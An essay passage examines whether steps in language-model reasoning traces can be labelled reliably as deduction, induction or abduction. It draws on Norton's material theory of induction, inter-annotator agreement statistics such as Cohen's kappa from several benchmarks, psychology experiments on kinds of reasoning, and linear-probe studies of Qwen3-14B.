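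Norton concludes that every good induction is good because of some fact about its subject matter, which he calls its material postulate. His slogan is "All induction is local." He says the same about inference to the best explanation. When a controlled study appears to show that prayer heals patients, a theist may accept divine intervention as the best explanation, while an atheist will suspect an unnoticed flaw in the study. Both are looking for the best explanation, but they have different beliefs about what can happen. Even judgments of simplicity depend on the subject. Someone fitting a curve to growth measurements will rightly prefer an exponential curve to a polynomial that fits equally well, because exponential functions appear in the laws of growth.

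In the certificate example, the fact that licenses the inference might be that the shop's engineers renew certificates by hand and often forget. If they switched to automatic renewal last month, the record of 18 in 20 is very weak evidence about today's outage, even though the number and the form of the inference are the same. An auditor of inductions would rightly ask whether the past outages are representative, but the answer depends on how the shop renews its certificates. An auditor of abductions would ask how plausible it is that the certificate expired, and would need the same fact.

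In *Author's responses*, Norton (2021) answers Alan Baker's proposal to rely on general patterns of induction as defaults until there is a reason not to, much like the rule that lightning strikes the tallest object. This is perhaps the best that a supporter of labelling can hope for, since the label would give the auditor a first test whose result local facts could overrule. Norton objects that the patterns mostly fail. For instance, Marie Curie could have described her radium chloride as something in Paris, or as something at 20°C, instead of by its crystal form, and almost none of these descriptions would have held for other samples.

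That is a good objection to a general theory of induction, but a weaker one to an auditor's rule of thumb. People use a lot of background knowledge to choose which properties to generalise about, and language models learn from what people have written. So a pattern that fails for most of the properties a logician could think of may still work for most of the inferences in real traces. An auditor could test the rule on traces whose conclusions someone has already checked.

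Kevin Davey goes further than Baker and defends inference to the best explanation as a standard for all subjects. Norton replies that nobody has defined explanation precisely enough for it to serve as such a standard. He also agrees with Davey that moving from "better than the alternatives" to "good enough to believe" is hard to justify, which is also van Fraassen's worry. Norton found the same weakness in many of the standard examples from the history of science.

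Aizawa (2026), in *A Material Theory of Abduction*, avoids the problem by requiring less of abduction. His example is a 1952 experiment by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley on a squid nerve fibre. They changed the voltage across the fibre's membrane and measured the current, first in seawater, then in a solution without sodium, then in seawater again. The initial inward current disappeared without sodium and largely came back in seawater. They attributed this current to sodium ions flowing into the fibre.

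Hodgkin and Huxley didn't explicitly discuss any rival explanation at that point in their paper, although the return to seawater counts against the idea that the other solution had damaged the fibre. Aizawa thinks the experiment gave them some reason to believe in the sodium current, because the flow of sodium would explain what they measured. He thinks full justification came only with many more experiments. If he is right, an auditor who required every abductive step to include a comparison with rival explanations would find fault with good physiology.

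Norton's theory has a problem of its own about where the licensing facts come from. Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, agrees that people should use such facts when they have them. He trusts *The Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because he knows that it is more reliable. But he doubts that induction can be local all the way down:

1. Norton holds that, to learn something by induction, one must already know the fact that licenses the induction.
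2. Before people had learned anything by induction, they could have known only what they had observed, what they could deduce from it and whatever one can know without experience.
3. The licensing facts in Norton's examples, such as the uniformity of the elements, are things that people learned by induction.
4. So it is hard to see what could have licensed the first induction.

Norton answers that such arguments wrongly assume that inductive support forms a hierarchy. Engineers investigating an outage don't need to settle this dispute, since they already know a great deal about software. But they should care about Kelly's first step. In his later reply, Norton writes that a fact can warrant an inference even if the scientist who draws it doesn't know the fact. On that view, an auditor who finds out that the shop renews its certificates by hand can approve the model's inference on that basis,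 even if renewal never appears in the trace. If the inference is warranted only when the reasoner knows the fact, the auditor must also look for signs that the model had that information.

*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues that the main disputes between theories of induction are about the proper standards and aims of induction, and that material facts don't settle these disputes. Norton would therefore need to explain how the right aims and standards depend on the case. In the outage, for example, two engineers may agree on every fact, including the probability of 0.43, and still disagree about whether to stop looking, because one is more afraid of a second outage and the other of losing another hour of sales. They have to decide which mistake would be worse, and knowing whether the model's step was an induction or an abduction won't help them.

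## How people and models assign the labels, and how often they disagree

The premise that competent labellers agree on a step's type is the easiest of the four to test, since it takes only two labellers and some traces. Almost no one seems to have published that test for deduction, induction and abduction, so most of the evidence comes from related sets of labels. Researchers who use the three types to build benchmarks for comparing models disagree about which tasks belong to which type.

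### Whether Sudoku is abductive

*MME-Reasoning* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) labels each of its 1,188 questions about pictures with one type of reasoning, according to the "dominant reasoning method required in its solution". A deductive question asks for a conclusion that follows necessarily from given premises and general rules, as in maths problems. An inductive question might ask for the pattern in a series of figures. An abductive question requires the solver to form hypotheses and then verify them, usually with many possible solutions to consider. The paper's examples of abduction include finding the fault in a circuit, but also Sudoku and chess problems that ask for mate in one move.

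Yuan and colleagues grant that a solver can in theory deduce the solution to a Sudoku, but they call Sudoku abductive because people in practice often assume a move, check whether it works and go back if it doesn't.

This seems to confuse a way of searching with a type of inference. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so the rules and the given digits entail every missing digit. A solver who tries a 5, finds that it leads to two 5s in the same row and rules it out has given a proof by contradiction, which is deductive. And a 5 that fits doesn't explain the digits around it the way a locked table explains a silent database. Elsewhere in their paper, Yuan and colleagues appeal to Peirce's arrangement of rule, case and result, by which inferring a missing digit from the rules and the given digits looks like deduction.

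Other benchmarks draw the boundary differently. *Graph of States* used the game of making 24 from given numbers as a contrast to explanatory tasks, whereas Yuan and colleagues' rule would class the game as abductive, because players try out combinations and check them. *AbductionBench* covers tasks in which a model selects or generates an explanation, but it also counts "candidate answers" as hypotheses in a trace, so a digit that a solver tries out could count as a hypothesis there too.

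These decisions affect what people conclude about models. Yuan and colleagues report that models do worse on abduction than on deduction, by an average of 5.4 percentage points for closed-source models and 9.8 for open-source ones. About a tenth of their questions are puzzles such as Sudoku whose answers a program checks against the rules, and all of these count as abductive. The scores of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, show how much depends on them:

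| GPT-4o's score by format | Deductive questions | Abductive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 36.3% | 48.3% |
| Free-form answer | 15.2% | 27.9% |
| Rule-checked puzzles | – | 7.0% |
| All formats | 29.0% | 27.9% |

In both of the other formats, GPT-4o scored 12 or 13 points higher on abductive questions than on deductive ones. Its overall abductive score is lower than its deductive score only because the puzzles are labelled abductive. If Yuan and colleagues had labelled them deductive, GPT-4o would have scored roughly 36% on abduction and 25% on deduction. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same change would close a gap of almost ten points. Salimi and colleagues suspected that differing definitions caused the conflicting findings about abduction, and here one borderline labelling decision is enough to produce such a conflict.

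Yuan and colleagues let a question have several labels for the abilities it tests, such as calculation or pattern analysis, but only one for the type of reasoning. In describing the labelling, they don't report how often two people chose the same type.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two labellers, Ana and Ben, read the same 100 steps and label each one without consulting the other. The figures are invented:

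| | Ben: deduction | Ben: induction | Ben: abduction | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: deduction** | 45 | 2 | 13 | 60 |
| **Ana: induction** | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| **Ana: abduction** | 1 | 5 | 14 | 20 |
| **Ben's total** | 50 | 15 | 35 | 100 |

Ana and Ben agree on 45 + 8 + 14 = 67 steps, but they would agree on some steps even if they labeled them at random. Ana labels 60% of the steps "deduction" and Ben 50%, so if they assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "deduction" about 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of the time. Both would say "induction" 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time and "abduction" 0.20 × 0.35 = 7% of the time. In total, they would agree by chance on 40% of the steps.

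Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the labellers have filled. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

> κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.67 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.27 / 0.60 = 0.45

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

By a common standard, 0.45 is poor, though whether it is good enough depends on the use. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, who asks for at least 0.800 and allows tentative conclusions from 0.667. He set these thresholds for his own coefficient, alpha, which also corrects for chance and can handle more than two labellers. For Ana and Ben, alpha is 0.44. Many published labels fall short of the standard. *Mining Legal Arguments* keeps three types of legal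 argument despite low agreement on them, and notes that many studies in its field use only one labeller or don't report agreement at all.

Raw agreement also sets an upper limit on the labellers' average accuracy. If every step has exactly one correct type, at least one labeller is wrong whenever they disagree. Ana and Ben have therefore made at least 33 mistakes in 200 labels, an average error rate of at least 16.5%. Two labellers who were each right 95% of the time could disagree on at most ten steps in a hundred.

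An auditor could raise the kappa by merging induction and abduction into one label, "non-deductive". The 13 steps that one labeler called an induction and the other an abduction would then count as agreements, so agreement would rise to 0.80. Chance agreement would also rise, to 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa would be 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. This is still under Krippendorff's lower threshold, because the other 20 disagreements are about whether a step is a deduction. The auditor would also no longer know from the label whether to ask about the sample or about rival explanations.

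Designers of labelling schemes often give up some descriptive detail so that labellers will agree more. *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024) describes an attempt to distinguish assumptions from inferences in works of political theory. The team dropped the distinction because they couldn't define it rigorously and their labellers kept disagreeing about it. They call their final scheme a compromise between reliability, cost and descriptive power. An auditor of reasoning can't drop the same distinction, because the auditor has to know which sentences are inferences before labelling them deductive, inductive or abductive.

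### When nearly every step has the same type

Kappa can be low even when two labellers almost always agree. In a long mathematical trace, nearly every step may be a deduction, so two labellers who marked every step "deduction" without reading it would agree perfectly.

In *AStockArena* (2026), a test of AI agents that make investment decisions, two labellers judged 1,293 cases as coherent or only partly so, and gave the same label to 1,221 of them, or 94.4%. But they labelled almost every case coherent, so they would have agreed on 89.1% of cases by chance. Kappa was only (0.944 − 0.891) / (1 − 0.891) = 0.49.

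*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls this the "kappa paradox". When one label dominates, expected agreement is close to observed agreement, so a small change in either can change kappa a lot. The paper concludes that kappa then measures how rare disagreement is instead of what it is about. Some statisticians prefer the coefficient Gwet's AC1, which was 0.94 for the same *AStockArena* judgements.

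The higher figure should not reassure an auditor. A called 15 cases only partly coherent and B called 77, and the published counts imply that they shared just 10 of these. They therefore agreed on about one in eight of the 82 cases that at least one of them flagged. If the rare label is the one that matters, as "abduction" would be in a supposed proof, then kappa should be low.

Kappas from different collections of traces are therefore hard to compare. Another set of labels in *AStockArena* had 97.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.94. In *OmniToM* (2026), which tests how well models track people's beliefs, a model also agreed with a human reference on 97.2% of one kind of label, but kappa was only 0.77 because the labels were so concentrated. If an auditor publishes the full table, like the one for Ana and Ben, readers can see which labels the agreement comes from.

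### People labelling arguments

There is little direct evidence on how well people agree when they label reasoning as deduction, induction or abduction. The closest studies come from research on how designers think. *Empirically analysing design reasoning patterns* (Cramer-Petersen, Christensen and Ahmed-Kristensen, 2018) examines what five design teams said aloud while generating ideas, and reports that abductive-deductive patterns dominated. *An Experimental Study of Reasoning in Design* (Cramer-Petersen and Ahmed-Kristensen) reports a brainstorming experiment in which people inferred most of their ideas deductively. Researchers can evidently apply the types to real speech, but in the brainstorming experiment they split abduction into an explanatory and an innovative kind and still needed the categories "Not Classified" and "Incomplete".

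There is more evidence about argument schemes, which are narrower patterns such as the argument from expert opinion, each with its own questions for testing it. In *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues had labellers apply Douglas Walton's schemes to arguments from the 2016 US presidential debates. Using a decision tree, the labellers reached a kappa of about 0.72, although some schemes remained hard to tell apart. This is encouraging for labelling in general, because Walton's schemes far outnumber Peirce's three types. Someone could write a decision tree for Peirce's types too, which would replace one hard choice with a series of easier ones.

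But some arguments fit none of the available labels. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) reports that when Walton examined a collection of real political arguments, 37.1% of them fitted none of the fourteen schemes he had selected, and he made up new schemes for those. Labellers who had only Peirce's three types would face the same problem with the argument for restoring yesterday's version of the shop's software. They might still agree on a label for it if they both habitually called any practical argument an induction.

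Labellers also tend to supply reasoning that the writer left out. In *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017), labellers chose a pattern to explain how one statement supported or attacked another, and agreed on 125 of 270 relations (46.3%). One labeller sometimes chose a pattern because it matched common knowledge, whether or not the writer had reasoned that way. For example, the labeller read an argument about the death penalty as relying on the idea that executions suppress murderers, because that argument is well known.

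The same thing could easily happen with the thirty punctual backups in the outage trace. A labeller who has run servers knows that a scheduler starts such jobs, so they may read that explanation into the step and call it an abduction, while a labeller who knows nothing about servers sees only the count and calls it an induction. An auditor needs expertise to judge the step, but that expertise can make it harder to label the step as written.

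### People and models labelling traces

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether one statement followed from another. Two people then independently labelled 34 traces from a model trained to reason at length and 34 from a related model without that training. They labelled each trace as a whole rather than step by step, and used four classes instead of deduction, induction and abduction. "Formal" meant that the trace relied on logical structure, "Everyday" that it relied on how people would naturally take the words, "Mixed" that it did both, and "Undetermined" that it expressed uncertainty. Agreement between the labellers (kappa) was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other.

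One trace is about whether "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home". Standard logic allows the inference, but most people would reject it. The model rejected it too, after discussing both the logical rule for "or" and the health risks of burning plastic. One labeller called the trace Everyday and the other Mixed.

Ozeki and colleagues suspected that the labellers saw the same things in a trace but weighed them differently. The labellers had also made separate yes-or-no judgements about whether each trace explicitly used logical language, appealed to everyday interpretation or expressed uncertainty. When the researchers used a fixed rule to derive the labels from these judgements, kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.48 for the reasoning model, but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for the other model. They conclude that the reasoning model's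 traces contain recognisable signals, while the other model's are more implicit and ambiguous.

These kappas are imprecise because each is based on only 34 traces, so a few changed labels would shift it noticeably. They may also understate agreement on single steps, since a whole trace has more room to mix styles than one inference does. The method still seems worth copying. An auditor could ask labellers whether a step's conclusion is presented as certain, whether the step includes observed cases and whether it includes a claim that something would explain the evidence, then work out the type from the answers. That would probably help with the inference about the locked tables, where explanation is mentioned explicitly, but much less with the one about the thirty backups, where that cue is missing.

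*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) comes closer to an audit, because its labels describe the reason stated in a trace for a decision. A model follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak. GPT-5 then reads the model's trace and assigns the stated reason for speaking to one of five types: correcting a fact, defining a concept, providing data, identifying a source, or synthesising and reframing what people have said.

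To check GPT-5's labels, two people labelled 120 of the traces without seeing each other's answers or the model's. They could also choose "no clear type". The results were odd:

| Labellers | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and GPT-5 | 55.0% | 0.42 |
| Annotator 2 and GPT-5 | 65.8% | 0.53 |
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 38.3% | 0.21 |

Each person agreed with the model much more than with the other person. If Mendi and Bent had used only one human labeller, as many studies do, they could have reported moderate agreement with the model. Instead, they conclude that people can't apply the five types reliably, and that an automatic labeller can't be more reliable than the scheme it applies.

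The published counts show how the model ended up in the middle. The two people agreed on 46 traces, and GPT-5 gave the same label to 41 of those. They disagreed on the other 74, where GPT-5 matched one of them 63 times and chose a label neither had chosen 11 times. Its choice in a disputed case is very weak evidence of which side is right. Systems that use models as judges, such as ARCHE, have the same problem.

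Neither annotator seems to have labelled at random, since random labels would have given a kappa near zero with GPT-5 as well. They appear to have understood the types differently. Annotator 2 chose "synthesis and reframing" 36 times, close to the model's 34, while annotator 1 chose it only 16 times. The annotators' most common disagreement, in 13 traces, was over whether a reason counted as providing data or as synthesis. Deduction, induction and abduction are older and more carefully defined than these five types, but the disputes over Harman and Copi show that people don't agree on their boundaries either.

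### Texts that divide everyone

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared people and models on a much larger scale. They took one yes-or-no label, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy, from each of 14 published political science studies. The three, all doctoral students, labelled 100 texts per study under written instructions, and 13 language models did the same.

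Agreement among the three people varied widely. Alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. Every model except the oldest agreed with the people about as much as the people agreed with each other, and this agreement also fell in the studies where people agreed less. In the seven studies where people agreed most, their average was 0.61, and these models' average agreement with them was between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the people's average was 0.28 and the models' averages were between 0.29 and 0.44.

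The models also tended to disagree on the same texts as people did. Nakamura and colleagues measured how divided the models were over a text with the formula 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. The result is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the studies with higher human agreement, the average was 0.075 for texts on which all three people agreed and 0.250 for texts that divided them. In the other studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

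An auditor could use this now. Running several models over a trace is inexpensive, and the steps on which they disagree are the ones most worth showing to a person. But unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models learn from much of the same text and may share habits, such as calling every inference that contains "must" a deduction. Nakamura and colleagues' finding also concerns yes-or-no questions about topics and tone, which are probably easier than choosing among three kinds of support.

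### Carelessness, vague instructions and steps with no single type

An auditor can't tell from a low kappa alone what to do about it, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the labellers are careless, the auditor needs better ones, and if the instructions are vague, the auditor needs to rewrite them. Neither will help if the text itself doesn't settle which type of reasoning it contains.

**Careless labelling** produces mistakes that the labeller would correct on a second look. The most direct check is giving people the same steps again a few weeks later. Someone who changes labels on easy steps, such as a line of algebra, is not paying attention. Comparing groups of labellers also helps. When Nakamura and colleagues gave some of the texts to 165 paid online workers, the workers agreed with the three researchers less than the models did, though they disagreed most on the same texts as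 the others. Text difficulty can't explain why the workers did worse overall, so lower effort or skill probably does.

Labellers can disagree for reasons other than carelessness, however. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns arguments that leave a part unstated. Different combinations of labellers worked on different batches of text under the same guidelines, and alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753. The researchers traced the differences mainly to who was labelling, not to the texts. Some labellers may have been careless, but certain pairs may also have happened to read the guidelines the same way.

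**Vague instructions** lead careful people to follow different rules, and their disagreements then often run mostly in one direction. In 13 cases Ana called a step a deduction and Ben called it an abduction, while the reverse happened only once. Random slips would have split more evenly. Perhaps Ana takes a plain "so" to mean that the conclusion is guaranteed, while Ben looks first for anything that sounds like an explanation. The disagreements in *AStockArena* were also lopsided, since in 67 of the 72, A found the case coherent and B found it only partly coherent. The two evidently put the boundary in different places, and a clearer definition might have brought them closer together.

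Rewriting the instructions is the best test. Nakamura and colleagues did this for one of their 14 labels, on whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. When the three researchers labelled the same texts again, their agreement (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had written the new instructions themselves, so some of the improvement may come from thinking the matter through together. But most of the recent models, which had no part in that, also agreed with them more. Two small older models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated.

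That result is the strongest reason to think labellers could agree more on the three types than the low kappas for other labels suggest. Many disputes over the types are about definitions, and written instructions can settle those disputes.

Rules can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, though. If the instructions said that every step with no hedging word is a deduction, a simple program could apply them and kappa would be 1. Every labeller would then mislabel the inference from thirty backups as a failed proof. Nakamura and colleagues make the same point about keyword counts, which anyone can replicate but which often miss the concept the researcher cares about. An auditor should therefore test new instructions on steps whose basis is known, as well as checking that labellers agree.

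**Real indeterminacy** remains when attentive people with clear instructions still disagree, and can each defend their label from the text. *Missci* (2024) gives an example from a related task, in which labellers reconstructed the fallacies by which people misrepresent scientific publications, mostly about COVID-19, and named the type of each fallacy. The researchers found that several names were often equally valid for the same piece of faulty reasoning, and recorded 550 interchangeable fallacies for 435 pieces. Alpha was 0.52 when they calculated agreement as if each piece could have only one name, so some of the measured disagreement came from labellers giving different correct answers.

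An auditor could check whether a step is indeterminate in this way by asking each labeller whether the other's label would also be acceptable. Labellers who were careless will usually admit a mistake, and labellers who follow different rules will usually defend their own label and reject the other. If both accept either label, the disagreement probably comes from the rule that allows only one label per step.

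A small experiment would give better evidence of why labellers disagree about a step. The auditor could write versions of the step that each add a sentence stating what the inference relies on, and give them to new labellers. For the thirty backups, one version could add "A scheduler starts the backup, which best explains why it was always on time" and another "I know nothing about why it starts then; I am going only by the record". If labellers split on the original but agree on "abduction" for the first version and "induction" for the second, they disagreed because the original didn't state what the inference relied on. If they still split on the expanded versions, the labelling instructions need revising. The experiment would not show which version matches what the model actually relied on.

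When some labels are uncertain, an auditor who only wants to describe a trace can report a range. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating it by counting the ambiguous texts first as all lacking the label and then as all having it. Ana and Ben both label 14 of the 100 steps as abductions, and at least one of them labels 41 that way. If the auditor treats all the disputed steps as ambiguous, the range is 14% to 41%. This is wide but more informative than Ana's 20% or Ben's 35% alone. The range doesn't help an auditor who has to pass or fail one of the 27 disputed steps.

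## Whether the labels describe the process behind an answer

When two labellers agree on every step, they agree only about the text of the trace. The fourth premise of the argument for auditing by type is that this text reflects the reasoning behind the answer closely enough for the audit. A trace can mention the right evidence and still fall short of that for type labels. For example, a model could use and report all thirty backup times, yet reach its conclusion about last night in a way that "induction" doesn't describe.

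### Kinds of problem and kinds of thinking

Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. Heit's *What Is Induction and Why Study It?* distinguishes two meanings of "deduction" and "induction". On the "problem view", they are kinds of question, and a researcher can tell them apart by reading the question. On the "process view", they are kinds of thinking, so a researcher can't tell from the question alone which one a person used to answer it.

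"All mammals have hearts, so dogs have hearts" is a deduction problem if we add the obvious premise that dogs are mammals. One person may answer it by applying the rule to the case. Another may already know that dogs have hearts and say yes without looking at the premise. A third may judge by similarity, finding the argument stronger the more the categories in the premise and the conclusion overlap. Several theories explain people's inductive judgements this way, and Heit points out that they also cover some valid arguments. In "Dogs have hearts, so dogs have hearts", the overlap is complete, so someone who only compared categories would rate the argument as perfectly strong. Other theorists have proposed that people solve deduction problems in general by estimating probabilities.

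Researchers long mixed up the two views, because those who studied deduction problems tended to be interested in different psychological theories from those who studied induction problems. If people do different things on the two kinds of problem, that doesn't show that deduction and induction are different processes, since the problems also differ in wording, content and difficulty.

An auditor who wants to learn how a model reasons needs labels that describe the process behind an answer, so it would help to know whether deduction, induction and abduction correspond to separate processes even in people.

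### Judging the same arguments twice

In *Two Kinds of Reasoning* (2001), the psychologist Lance Rips separated problem from process by giving participants the same arguments with different instructions. Some judged whether each argument was deductively correct, and others judged whether it was inductively strong. He was testing the idea that people place every argument on a single mental scale of strength, much like Skyrms's, and only set a higher threshold for "correct" than for "strong". If they do, an argument rated above another for correctness should never be rated below it for strength.

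Rips therefore used arguments in which logic and common sense pull apart:

- Jill rolls in the mud and Jill gets clean. So Jill rolls in the mud.
- Jill rolls in the mud. So Jill rolls in the mud and Jill gets dirty.

The argument that Jill gets clean is valid because its conclusion repeats part of the premise, but the premise is odd. The argument that she gets dirty is invalid, though anyone would expect its conclusion to be true. People judging correctness accepted arguments like the "clean" one more often, and people judging strength accepted arguments like the "dirty" one more often. Rips concluded that people have distinct ways of evaluating arguments, though those judging correctness still called 20% of the incorrect arguments valid. He tried three wordings of each instruction and found no differences between them.

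Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, pointed out that the order of the two arguments could change even if everyone used a single scale. People asked about strength may have felt freer to use what they know about mud, which in effect added a premise to the argument. To rule this out, they replaced the content with letters, as in "Jill does D and Jill does R, so Jill does D". They gave eight such arguments to 80 students, half of whom judged whether the conclusion necessarily followed and half whether it was plausible. In a second experiment, 96 people judged arguments about categories, such as "All birds have property C, so all robins have property C" and its invalid reverse.

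| | Asked whether the conclusion must be true | Asked whether the conclusion is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Letters:** accepted valid arguments | 89% | 93% |
| **Letters:** accepted invalid arguments | 22% | 55% |
| **Letters:** average d′ | 1.68 | 0.93 |
| **Categories:** accepted valid arguments | 92% | 88% |
| **Categories:** accepted invalid arguments | 24% | 57% |
| **Categories:** average d′ | 1.69 | 0.78 |

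The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory and describes how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of valid arguments a person accepts, F is the share of invalid arguments they accept, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. In the simplest version of the single-scale theory, a stricter bar lowers both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged, because the distance between the two groups of arguments stays the same. But d′ was much higher when people judged necessity, so Heit and Rotello concluded that moving the bar couldn't explain the difference between the conditions.

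That conclusion depends on how positions on the scale turn into answers. Lassiter and Goodman (2012), in *How many kinds of reasoning?*, suggested that the difference came from the words "necessary" and "plausible". In their model, people estimate the probability p of the conclusion given the premises, and the question's wording then raises p to some power:

> probability of accepting "It is M that C" = p^α

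M is a word such as "plausible", and α is a number that depends on the word. The model also allows for some random answers. The wording should make no difference to a valid argument, because its p is 1 and 1 to any power is 1. For weaker arguments, the wording can matter a lot. If we set α to 1 for conclusions without any such word, the results put α at about 1.38 for "necessary" and 0.24 for "plausible". An argument with p = 0.5 would then be acceptable as "necessary" 38% of the time and as "plausible" 85% of the time. So the gap between valid and invalid arguments is much wider for "necessary", although both words use the same scale.

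Lassiter and Goodman tested this on 485 people by changing one word in the conclusion. People accepted invalid arguments 41% of the time with "necessary" and 82% of the time with "plausible", and d′ was again higher for "necessary" (1.15 against 0.63). This change was enough to reproduce the pattern that Heit and Rotello had considered incompatible with a single scale. The fit isn't perfect, because people also accepted fewer valid arguments with "necessary" (82% against 94%), which suggests that they didn't give every valid argument a probability of 1.

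Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) point out in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* that acceptance rates can't go above 100% or below 0%, so the same difference in perceived strength may produce a large gap in answers in one task and a small gap in another. Unequal gaps are therefore weak evidence of two processes. A more demanding test, called state-trace analysis, plots each kind of argument by its acceptance rate in both tasks. If all the points lie on one rising curve, a single underlying quantity can account for them. When the researchers reanalysed experiments from nine papers that defenders of two processes had cited as key evidence, many of the supposed effects disappeared.

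The same approach has mostly favoured a single scale for deduction and induction. In *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018) tested a large set of models on three collections of data and rejected every testable model with two dimensions. The only model that fitted all three collections had one dimension of strength, with separate thresholds for the two kinds of judgement. In *The dimensionality of reasoning* (2018), Hayes, Stephens and colleagues put people under time pressure or gave them something to remember while they judged arguments. Logical validity affected judgements of necessity more than judgements of plausibility, and believability showed the reverse pattern. A two-process theory would predict this, but a single dimension was still enough to explain the results.

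Rips's original finding is harder to explain this way because the conditions differed in order, not just in the size of the gap. If people had exactly the same information in both conditions, no single rising curve could fit his results. But people may have used more background knowledge in one condition, and Lassiter and Goodman report no similar reversal in their own experiment or in Heit and Rotello's work. They allow that Rips's reversal may be real and depend on details of the materials.

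A single dimension doesn't prove that there is only one process either, since several mental processes could contribute to one overall impression of strength. Even two-process theories don't usually assign one process to deduction and the other to induction. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* describes an account in which quick associative thinking and slower analysis both contribute to both kinds of judgement, in different proportions. So neither side in this dispute gives an auditor much reason to treat "deduction" as the name of a distinct mental operation. These experiments also left out abduction and asked people to judge finished arguments, whereas a model's trace is meant to show how the model reached its conclusion.

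### Looking for the types inside a model

Researchers can inspect a model's internal states directly. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave it 750 multiple-choice questions, 250 for each type of reasoning. The deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0, a test of formal logical reasoning, and the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The abductive ones came from αNLI, in which the model reads two observations and picks the hypothesis that best explains them.

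At each layer, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Sahoo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to identify the type of question from the hidden state. At layer 32, the probe was 100% accurate on questions held back from its training. The hidden states for the three types also formed clearly separate clusters. Many researchers would take this as evidence that the model represents each type of reasoning in a distinct way.

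But every deductive question came from LogiQA, so a probe that recognised LogiQA's style would also score 100%. The probe could also have identified αNLI questions by their two options, since LogiQA and ARC questions have four. When Sahoo and colleagues left out αNLI, the probe still distinguished the other two sets almost perfectly, but it could have done so by their vocabulary or subject matter.

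Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format. They used a regression to predict each hidden state from the question's source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

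This control is too strong to support that conclusion. Suppose one number in the hidden state tracked the type of reasoning, averaging 5 for deductive questions, 3 for inductive ones and 1 for abductive ones. All the deductive questions come from LogiQA, so the regression would learn to predict about 5 for LogiQA, 3 for ARC and 1 for αNLI. After the subtraction, all three averages would be close to 0, and a linear probe's accuracy would fall to about chance whether the original difference came from format or from reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the control may remove "genuine signal alongside format information", and suggest removing only the effects of the number of options and the response length. That would leave differences in vocabulary and subject matter, so a probe that still succeeded would be weak evidence that the hidden state tracks the type of reasoning.

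They also report that a classifier given only the number of options identified the type 33.3% of the time. This is puzzling, because the figure should be about 67%. Questions with two options always come from αNLI, and guessing the same type for all the others would get half of them right.

The probe result still shows that 100% accuracy is no evidence of separate reasoning processes when each type of reasoning comes from its own dataset, as it does in much of this research. The hidden states also came from the last token of the question, before the model had written any of its answer. So even a probe that truly detected "deduction" there would have shown only that the model recognised a kind of problem, not how it went on to solve it.

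#### The model's written reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues also checked whether the model's written reasoning traces matched the intended type. They wrote a description of each type, such as applying a known rule to reach a necessary conclusion, and used the model's hidden states to measure which description each trace most resembled. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.14). They infer that the model uses "a largely uniform reasoning strategy" for all three types of question.

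The match is low, but if it covers all 750 traces it is clearly better than chance, which would rarely move the figure by more than three or four points. A mismatch can also have causes other than a uniform strategy. Similarity to a short description is a crude way to classify a trace, and may depend more on its topic than on its inferences. The intended label may also be wrong. A model that answers a science question by applying a law it has learned is arguably making a deduction, even though the question comes from the "inductive" set. Sahoo and colleagues admit that their assignment of types to datasets is imperfect. They think this strengthens their point about the probe, which seems right, but it weakens the result about the traces, because when a label is wrong, a trace that doesn't match it may be a better guide to the type.

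#### Pushing the model towards another type

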